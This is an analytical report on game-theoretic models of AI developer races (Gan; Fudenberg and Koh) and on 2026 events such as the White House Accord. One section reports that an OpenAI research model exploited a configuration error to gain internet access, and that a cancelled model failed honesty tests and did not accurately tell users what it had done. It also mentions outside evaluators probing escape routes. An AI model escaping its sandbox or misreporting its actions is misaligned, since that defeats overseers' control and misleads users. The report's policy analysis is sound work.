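Gan's model calculates how much danger a competing developer will accept to save a month, using the hazard and cumulative hazard explained earlier. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The larger the share, the sooner the developer reaches the end of the takeoff period, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At that point each developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A catastrophe at any developer before then destroys every developer's stake.

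A developer that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards speed. With Gan's value of κ = 0.075, a developer one year ahead of two rivals that arrive at the same time has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

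Let V be the value of a month, meaning the amount by which an extra month of development time lowers the cumulative hazard. If V is 5 percent, a month's delay by the whole industry lowers H by 0.05. A developer compares the danger of saving a month with what it gains:

1. **The cost.** If one developer out of N arrives a month sooner, industry hazard rises by only V/N, since the others haven't changed their pace.
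2. **The gain from getting paid sooner.** This is r, the monthly discount rate.
3. **The gain in the contest.** Starting from level odds of 1/N, a month's head start raises the chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by the prize and dividing by what the developer expects to have at the end, Π/N + B, gives κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.
4. **The balance.** The developer stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

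V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A developer delays another month only if doing so lowers cumulative hazard by at least that much.

In the main case there are three developers, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The hurdle is the sum of

- 0.25 percent for the discount rate,
- 0.50 percent because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and
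- 7.5 percent for the contest, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

The total is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule sets one pace for everybody, nobody gains a head start and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. Competing developers therefore need a safety gain about 33 times as large to justify a month's delay.

For example, a month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 5 percent would easily pass the common rule's test. A single developer would count only a third of that reduction, about 1.7 percent. Since it would gain 2.75 percent from arriving sooner, it would refuse the delay.

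### What racing does to the chance of catastrophe

In Gan's main case, the three competing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they put only 0.06 percent into research, which is close to a halt, and take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the chance is still 47 percent.

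Gan took the 75 percent starting assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's inputs describe a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. Gan also reports a case that starts from 25 percent, in which a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. In that case, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

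Gan also didn't measure how strongly the market rewards speed. Gan assumed that competing developers put half their computing power into research, and chose the κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 percent contest term is therefore the amount needed to explain the assumed pace. It shows that impatience and the shared hazard alone couldn't explain a race that fast, but it isn't evidence that real developers are racing at that speed.

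How much of the extra risk comes from the contest and how much from the shared hazard depends on which is removed first. If the prize stopped rewarding speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the result under the common rule. If each developer first had to count all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and only 39 percent of the gap would be left to attribute to the contest. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to any advantage from speed.

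The calibration also fails for some plausible inputs. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent, but the model can't reproduce the assumed pace when the starting probability is below about 11.8 percent. Below that threshold, developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize for being first. The calibration fails too if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, because each month at a dangerous level then adds so much hazard that finishing quickly looks safer.

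Competition reduces the benefit of safety improvements in this model but doesn't eliminate it. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But safer development makes moving fast less dangerous, so developers raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

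### The number of developers in Gan's model

Adding developers raises the hurdle, because each one counts a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan keeps the prize at three times the value of each business and gives every developer its own computing power:

| Developers | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
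| 2 | 5.0 percent | 11 percent | 53 percent |
| 3 | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 4 | 10.6 percent | 95 percent (the maximum) | 81 percent |

These figures assume that, at a given pace, the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard. In reality, each new developer adds its own dangerous systems. If each developer's hazard stays fixed instead, the hurdle is highest with three developers and falls slightly after that, so each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more sources of danger.

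The industry's total risk can therefore rise even when existing developers become more careful. With a fixed hazard per developer, a fourth competitor could make the other three slightly more careful and still leave the public in more danger.

### Does a bigger catastrophe make firms more careful?

The models differ most on whether greater danger holds firms back. In Choi and colleagues' model, competing firms still keep a sufficiently risky system off the market. In Gan's model, developers also respond to danger, but each weighs only its own part of it.

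*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the threat of catastrophe does not deter players from deploying early, however severe the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting someone else deploy. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that people who expect a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

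Whether competition makes a firm less careful depends on whether the firm believes its own restraint would change the outcome. In Gan's model it would, because each developer adds its own hazard and slowing down removes some of it. But if a rival would cause the same catastrophe a week later, waiting would not prevent it. So a developer that believes its competitors are about as dangerous as itself and certain to go ahead has little reason to hold back, even if it takes the danger seriously.

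Enmity (e) has a similar effect. Armstrong's teams lose everything in a disaster, but they also lose heavily if a rival succeeds. A company that would rather see a competitor win than risk a catastrophe has a low e and takes more care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on Armstrong's model, notes that firms might have this preference if being first isn't very valuable or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on.

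### Where the models agree and disagree

| Model | What care costs a firm | What a catastrophe costs it | Effect of more firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A lower chance of winning | Everything, whoever causes it | Usually less care |
| Choi and colleagues | Sales in period 1 and a share of the later market | Its liability, which may be less than the harm | Not studied |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources it could have spent on speed | A loss, even if it never joined the race | Less care |
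| Gan | A later arrival and worse odds of the prize | Everything, whoever causes it | A higher hurdle, with one exception |

In these models, competition makes firms less careful when speed brings a private reward and part of the danger falls on others. In Armstrong's model, every team chooses complete safety if nobody minds who wins (e = 0). In Choi's, firms don't release early to get ahead if the first mover keeps only half of the market (k = 1/2). In Gan's, removing the reward for speed lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 0.75 percent, and the rest comes from sharing the hazard.

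A first-mover advantage that looks weak in sales figures could be strong enough to drive a race, provided the prize is very large. At Gan's κ, a seven-week lead (the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index) raises a developer's chance of the prize only from 33 to about 36 percent, but the same κ produces a hurdle 33 times the common rule's.

The models differ on whether information about rivals makes firms more careful. In Armstrong's model, learning about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In Choi's, seeing how a rival's release turns out can persuade a firm to wait. Gan considers a more extreme case, in which every developer publishes its research findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, each developer's work advances everyone equally, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Rivals can use a published method to catch up, but from a benchmark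 score they learn only that they are behind. Real publication falls well short of Gan's ideal because it comes late, leaves out private research and also reaches foreign competitors.

Most of this theory explains why an industry moves too fast, rather than why one release makes another developer less careful. The firms choose their strategies at the same time, expecting their rivals to be fast, so they aren't reacting to a release. Choi's fear-of-missing-out case and Armstrong's leader with a shrinking lead come closest to describing such a reaction. In Gan's main case, a small change in one developer's pace doesn't affect the others' pace, but a larger change does.

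### How much care costs a firm

All four models rely on the assumption that firms lose time or position by being careful, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* states this assumption explicitly. Without it, Armstrong's teams would give up nothing by choosing complete safety.

The risk also depends on how much safety lowers a team's score. If each unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the effect in Armstrong's formula would be the same as doubling μ. With five teams, e = 1 and an original μ of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent. If each unit lowered the score by a fifth of a unit, the chance would fall to zero. Safety methods that lower scores less could therefore weaken a race without any agreement between the competitors. In Gan's results, however, developers use part of any safety improvement to go faster, which limits the benefit.

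Gan's results also depend on the assumption that waiting produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure. If developers learned nothing about safety by waiting, V would be negative, and neither competing developers nor an industry under a common rule would have any reason to slow down.

The models also treat safety as a single quantity, so they can't represent a company that responds to pressure by keeping the precautions that help sell its product but cutting its tests for rare disasters.

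## Does one developer's restraint lower the others' risk?

If a release can make rivals less careful, a developer that slows down or holds back a model might make them more careful. Gan used his model of competing developers to calculate how much one company could achieve this way. In the calculation, one of three developers cuts research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the pace that a rule binding all three would set, and stays there whatever the others do. The other two respond by cutting their research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve.

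About 14 of the 18 points of that fall come from the slower developer's own systems, and the other 4 from its rivals' reaction. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and each of the three developers contributes 0.46. Slowing to the common rule's pace cuts one developer's contribution to 0.02. If the other two carried on as before, the total would be 0.94 and the chance of catastrophe about 61 percent, which is 14 points lower.

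Milder restraint gets less of a reaction. The third column below follows from Gan's other figures in the same way.

| Research by the restrained developer | Research by each rival | Chance of catastrophe if rivals don't react | Chance once they react | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 61 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 67 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
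| 10 percent | 46 percent | 69 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |

No developer could lower the risk much by acting alone. Even if one shut down and posed no danger, two rivals racing at the old pace would still leave a 60 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Why rivals might speed up instead

In Gan's model, one developer's slowdown affects the others only by changing their odds of winning the commercial prize. It doesn't change how dangerous their research is. When one of three evenly matched developers drops back, the other two each go from a one in three chance of winning to nearly one in two. The contest between them is now closer, so a month's head start shifts the odds more, giving both a reason to hurry. But each also expects to earn more, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe.

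For a developer with a probability *p* of winning, a month's head start raises its expected payoff by the proportion

κ·Π·p(1 − p) / (B + Π·p),

where Π, B and κ are the prize, each developer's ordinary business and the market's reward for speed, as before. With Gan's values (κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B), the gain is 2.5 percent when p is one third and 2.25 percent when p is one half. The racing hurdle therefore drops from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent a month. The two rivals slow down somewhat, but they are still racing.

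With a smaller prize, the other developers may respond to one developer's slowdown by speeding up. Gan shows that after a slight slowdown by one of N developers, the others slow down if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to each developer's ordinary business, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is less. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business. In Gan's main case it is worth exactly three times, so they don't react to a slight slowdown. With five developers, the threshold is 15 times.

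The condition is easier to meet if one of three developers drops out completely. By the formula above, the other two then slow down if the prize is worth more than one ordinary business. Nobody has measured the prize's value, so the model doesn't show which way real rivals would react.

Gan also finds that a voluntary promise by all three developers to keep to the common rule's pace wouldn't last, because each would do better by breaking it. At that pace, a developer that saved a month would add only 0.08 percent to the danger it counts as its own, but would gain 2.75 percent from arriving sooner.

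### When a slowdown can hold

In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and keep it, so none can respond when a rival speeds up or slows down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change pace at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's readiness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

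A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, if both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their capability rises faster by 0.5 and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. A firm that keeps to the safe pace while the other races gives up more, (1 − g)α = 1, because it loses the full benefit of its own progress. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce a racing firm's value as much as the changing hazard it actually faces.

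| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and permanent restraint can't hold |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and keeping to the safe pace are possible |
| Above 1 | Keeping to the safe pace is possible, and racing whatever happens is not |

The middle row is closest to what AI executives describe. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms are level at the threshold. By the paper's formulas, per unit of its current profits, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace forever and 0.345 if both race, so both would be about 16 percent better off if they slowed down.

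A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens does better by racing from the start. Its payoff is then 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 if it keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then races. Slowing down lowers its payoff by 1.5 percent and adds only a short period of safety. The same firm would gain from slowing down if it expected the rival to slow down too.

The threat of a renewed race sustains the restraint. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is low enough to make this threat believable, firms that start level can maintain permanent restraint exactly when it is worth more to each of them than racing.

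A leader that slows down shouldn't expect its rival to slow down at once. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and only then do both keep to the safe pace. So if a rival continues at full speed after the leader pauses, the leader can't tell at first whether the rival will cooperate once it catches up or never intends to.

How much a pause by the leading firm achieves depends on which firms create the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the more advanced firm creates danger, so the pause protects everyone until the rival catches up. If the leader is seven weeks ahead, the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index, that protection lasts about seven weeks. In Gan's model, the rival's own systems are dangerous throughout the pause.

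Restraint is also harder to start late. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it races forever in this equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while its existing systems remained dangerous.

### Hidden models

All of this assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other is. In practice, developers use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

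Their formulas give the longest lag at which restraint can hold. With the values above and a constant hazard above the threshold, it is about 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 if it is 0.75, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. If the hazard is 1 or more, restraint can hold at any lag, and if it is below 0.5, restraint can't hold even if the lag is very short. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms that consider the technology only moderately dangerous need to see each other's unreleased work almost immediately for restraint to hold, while firms that consider it very dangerous can wait much longer.

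Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outside experts, such as METR's staff, who follow a company's internal research and can report on models it hasn't released. A company might want them out of self-interest, because its rival has less reason to race if the company can prove it hasn't secretly raced ahead.

### Slow detection and distrust

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at a more drastic choice, in which each of two firms can permanently stop development. It assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. At that point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and want to stop too.

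This reasoning fails when news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stops first freezes its own technology, while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps improving and prolongs the danger. In the paper's numerical example, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if firms race. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists when firms see each other's decisions immediately.

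Faster news rules out the endless race in this example, but the firms still don't stop promptly. Each wants to stop second, because the second firm keeps a small lead from the period before it heard that the first had stopped. Both therefore continue for a while, and technology goes past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When news travels quickly, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in the news.

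Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two units of time, their formulas give three outcomes:

- If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival would ever stop, neither firm stops and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there are two equilibria, one in which reasonable firms stop immediately and one in which nobody does.
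- Above about 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it heard the news. At 50 percent, the chance that two reasonable firms both race forever is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth a lot. With a milder hazard, firms would need to trust each other more. More generally, firms can fully understand the danger and want to stop, yet still race to disaster in every equilibrium because each doubts the other.

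Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that one firm's exit might lead the others to race for longer. This could happen if the danger depends on every firm near the frontier and not only on the leader, because each exit would then make the race safer for the firms that remain. Gan's model has no such effect, because the extra hazard from speeding up is the same however many rivals have slowed down.

### Is it safer for developers to know more about each other?

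Armstrong and colleagues found that the race they modelled was safest when no team knew anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh generally found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams each choose a safety level once, so they can't use the information to make an agreement or respond when someone breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so a firm that slows down can see whether its rival does the same.

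Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams should share information about capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it secret. But they warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Transparency isn't always helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's work either. If news travels fast, a firm loses little by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In their example, each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Both firms can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the race is no longer the only outcome. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, though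 only among firms that trust each other very little.

The two lines of research are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between kinds of information. To enforce a slowdown, a developer needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace, but not the rival's exact benchmark scores. In Armstrong's model, knowing those scores tempts a leader to cut corners. An embedded evaluator could report only breaches of the agreed pace and keep the rest confidential. Developers would still learn something if the evaluator reported nothing, since a rival that hasn't breached the agreed pace can't be far above it.

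### Calls to slow down in 2026

Several AI executives have publicly described the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

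In September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people had also signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

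Public support of this kind could matter in the middle case, where firms race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. But a company that intended to keep racing could easily make the same statements, and it would benefit if its rivals believed it was about to slow down. The statements are weak evidence that a company will slow down unless it also gives up something it wouldn't have given up anyway.

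### OpenAI's pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI's restraint went beyond statements. In August it put a major training run on hold over cyber risks, as Help Net Security reported. In September one of its internal research models exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 1 October it resumed internal use of those models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. By then it had added safeguards and cut the models off from the internet during training.

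OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said that, besides the user authorisation problem described earlier, the model was not good enough at telling users what it had done.

These decisions probably reduced the risk from OpenAI's own systems, at least for a time, but they are a poor test of whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI stopped because its models had misbehaved, and it resumed when it was satisfied with its own safeguards. Neither decision depended on what a competitor did, so rivals had no reason to think that slowing down would keep OpenAI slow, or that speeding up would make it resume.

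The pause was also short. In Gan's scenario, if one of three racing developers takes a month longer, the cumulative hazard falls by about 2.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to about 74.3 percent. If all three take a month longer, it drops to about 73 percent. These figures only indicate the rough size of the effect, because a pause isn't quite the same as the steady slowdown in Gan's model, and the scenario begins with more capable AI than companies had in September 2026. The effect of one company pausing for a few weeks would be too small to show up in any outside measure of risk, even if its rivals had paused too.

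The rivals' response is hard to establish. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, after OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 and before OpenAI had released a replacement. But Haiku is a small model, and its launch doesn't show that Anthropic sped up to exploit the gap. Bloomberg's account of the GPT-6.2 launch describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers and mentions no rival that slowed down in response. The most important evidence would be how each company divided its computing power between capability and safety research in those weeks, but companies don't publish that.

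The episode is better evidence of how much a developer loses by holding back a model. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the price. If the claim is right, OpenAI stayed competitive despite a delay of nearly two months, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time. Developers may therefore overestimate this loss. But one case can't show that they do, partly because releasing a model that ignores its users' instructions would have lost OpenAI customers.

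Outside checks continued after the pause. On 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their work shows that a developer can let outsiders look for flaws it would rather keep private. But METR and Redwood were looking for ways a model could escape, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators would check how fast a developer was moving.

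### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put in place four layers of control, which Gan describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
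2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Its text suggests that governments might eventually turn the four steps into law. The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

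The accord could still reduce risk if audits made companies do more safety work. Gan calculated what would happen if every developer had to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research:

| Share spent on safety | Share that racing developers spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
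| 10 percent | 59 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

The developers use part of the extra safety to go faster, as they do when safety research becomes more productive. Interpolating between Gan's results for different rates of safety learning suggests that a 25 percent safety share would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent if developers kept their research at 50 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 53.6 percent, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost. The remaining improvement is still large, and slightly larger than what one developer achieves by slowing almost to a halt alone.

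Gan's model probably overstates the speedup in the 25 percent case. Developers in that case spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on research, which leaves nothing for customers. The model doesn't penalize them for this, because their payoff doesn't include revenue during development. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money, so it would have to cut back on research.

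Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress widens the range of cases in which restraint can hold. It makes racing less dangerous, as in Gan's model, but it also raises the speed at which firms can advance safely, so they give up less growth by staying within that limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the second effect is at least as strong as the first. But as long as safety progresses more slowly than a racing firm, racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard is low enough. Audits that improve safety research could therefore make an agreement on speed easier to keep, but they wouldn't bring one about.

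The accord's third layer might also help if the outside auditors could tell the other signatories that a company was racing ahead with an unreleased model. That would shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive. But the accord doesn't ask auditors to do this, and it contains no agreed pace for them to check.

### What a common rule would add

In Gan's calculations, a common rule does much better than restraint by one company, because it removes the head start that makes rushing profitable. Turning the accord's four layers into law wouldn't remove that head start, because companies would have to audit their models but could still develop them at any speed.

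If everyone complied with a common rule, nobody's position in the race would change, so a company that secretly sped up would gain just as much as it does now. The rule would need monitoring good enough to catch cheating quickly. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel restricting what it sells. The law firm Crowell & Moring has said that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and that US guidance already provides for case-by-case review of some joint research and standard-setting instead of an outright ban.

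## Is the combined risk larger than the sum of the separate risks?

Developers' risks are superadditive if the total is larger than the sum of the risks each would pose without rivals. This happens if developers make each other more dangerous, and a rule that applies to all of them is most useful in that case. If they don't, the total equals the sum, and a regulator could deal with the companies one at a time.

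An exact test uses cumulative hazard, H. For three developers over the same period, the risks are superadditive when

H(A, B and C all active) > H(A alone) + H(B alone) + H(C alone).

"Alone" means that the developer has no rivals to react to.

Cumulative hazard suits this test because independent hazards add exactly. *Series System Theory* derives this rule for a machine that fails as soon as any one of its parts fails. If two independent parts have cumulative hazards H₁ and H₂, the machine's chance of surviving is e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂), which equals e^(−(H₁ + H₂)). The AI industry resembles such a machine if one developer's catastrophe is enough to harm everybody. In that case, if developers neither influence one another nor share flaws, their combined cumulative hazard equals the sum of their separate ones.

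### Why adding probabilities misleads

Adding the separate risks from independent developers overstates their combined risk. If two such developers each have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent. The sum is 60 percent because it counts twice the cases in which both do. For two developers at 60 percent each, the sum would be 120 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

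Suppose each of two developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe when alone and p + d when both compete, and their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p − d)² = 2(p + d) − (p + d)².

This exceeds 2p only if 2d > (p + d)². The increase d therefore has to be larger than 1 − p − √(1 − 2p), which grows quickly with p:

| Risk of each when alone | Sum of the two | Increase per developer needed to pass the sum |
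|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 0.005 points |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.56 points |
| 30 percent | 60 percent | 6.8 points |
| 40 percent | 80 percent | 15.3 points |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | No increase is enough |

Adding probabilities instead of cumulative hazards makes little difference at low risk, but at high risk it can hide a large effect. Suppose two developers' failures are independent and competition raises each developer's risk from 30 to 35 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 58 percent, which is less than the 60 percent obtained by adding the original risks, even though both developers have become more dangerous. The combined cumulative hazard is 0.86, which is more than the 0.71 obtained by adding the original hazards. When failures are independent, any increase in the developers' risks, however small, makes the combined hazard exceed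 the sum of the original hazards.

### Reaction and overlap

When failures aren't independent, an increase may not be enough. The total can be written as

H(all active) = sum of the hazards alone + reaction − overlap.

Reaction is how much the developers' own hazards change because they have rivals. It includes induced risk, and it is negative if rivals make a developer more careful. Overlap is the hazard that is counted more than once when the developers' hazards are added together, because either developer would have caused the same disaster. The risks are superadditive when reaction is larger than overlap.

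In the example at the start, A's release raised B's cumulative hazard over a year from 0.12 to 0.18. If A's hazard stays at 0.12 and their failures are independent, the total is 0.30, compared with 0.24 if A had not affected B. If instead both models share a flaw that accounts for 0.08 of each developer's hazard and always causes both to fail at once, the total is 0.22. This is less than 0.24, even though A's release made B more dangerous.

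Many warnings about AI races don't distinguish between adding more risks and making each risk larger. Grey and Segerie write that systems with manageable risks can become much more dangerous through competition, but they don't estimate by how much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI development carries several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse of systems that do what their users want, and that a catastrophe becomes more likely as the number of risks grows. It also argues that racing raises each risk, because developers put speed ahead of precautions. Only the argument about racing implies superadditive risk, because independent risks add up to no more than their sum.

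*International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small marginal risks could add up to a large one, but this can happen without the combined risk exceeding the sum of the separate risks. Ten releases that each carry a 1 percent risk have a combined risk of nearly 10 percent even if no developer reacts to another.

### Three developers in Gan's model

Gan's figures allow a comparison of the combined risk with the sum of the separate risks, though he doesn't make it. The calculation uses his variant in which each developer adds a fixed hazard at a given pace, so three developers create three times the hazard of one.

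A developer without rivals can't lose the commercial prize, so it weighs only its impatience against the danger of its own systems. It puts 0.33 percent of its computing power into capability research, takes 55 months, and has about a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three such developers, each behaving as if the others didn't exist, would have a combined chance of about 12 percent, or a cumulative hazard of 0.125. When the three race, the chance is 75 percent and the cumulative hazard is 1.39, about 11 times the sum of their separate hazards.

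Most of the increase in risk comes from adding the first rival. Gan's case in which one of three developers nearly stops closely approximates a race between two. The chance of catastrophe with two racing developers would be about 56 percent, compared with 8 percent if neither affected the other.

The combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks only because developers compete for the prize. If speed earned no prize, a developer with rivals would choose the same pace as a lone developer, because the first ignores the harm it might do to its rivals' businesses and the second has no rivals to harm.

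In Gan's lower-risk case, racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. A lone developer carries a risk of about 3.6 percent, and three developers who don't affect one another carry a combined risk of about 10 percent. The racing hazard is about 2.6 times the sum of the three separate hazards. If the racing risk is about 12 percent, the ratio falls to one, because the danger is too small to make even a lone developer go slower than the racing pace.

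These ratios depend heavily on how fast a lone developer would go. Gan's lone developer is extremely patient, partly because nothing it earns before the end of the period counts in the model. A real one would have investors and might want better AI systems to sell long before then. The table keeps the risk from three racing developers at 75 percent and varies the pace each would choose alone.

| Share of computing power a lone developer puts into capability research | Chance of catastrophe from three unaffected developers | Racing hazard compared with the sum |
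|---|---|---|
| 0.33 percent (Gan's model) | 12 percent | 11 times |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 2.7 times |
| 10 percent | 52 percent | 1.9 times |
| 25 percent | 66 percent | 1.3 times |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | Equal |

The factor of 11 therefore follows from Gan's assumptions, not from measurement. If waiting taught developers nothing about safety, a lone developer would go as fast as a racing one, and the combined risk would again equal the sum. Because Gan adds the developers' hazards together, his model also includes no overlap between them.

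### If only the leading model is dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh make the opposite assumption about overlap in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where only the most capable firm creates danger. Three equally capable developers are then exactly as dangerous as one, and competition would have to more than triple the leader's hazard before the combined risk exceeded the sum of the separate risks.

Dividing Gan's ratios by three gives a rough estimate of the effect. The ratio in the main case falls from 11 to about 3.7, so the combined risk is still larger than the sum of the separate risks. In the lower-risk case it falls from 2.6 to about 0.9, so the combined risk is slightly smaller than the sum. This estimate assumes that every developer keeps the same pace, but developers might choose differently if only the leader created danger.

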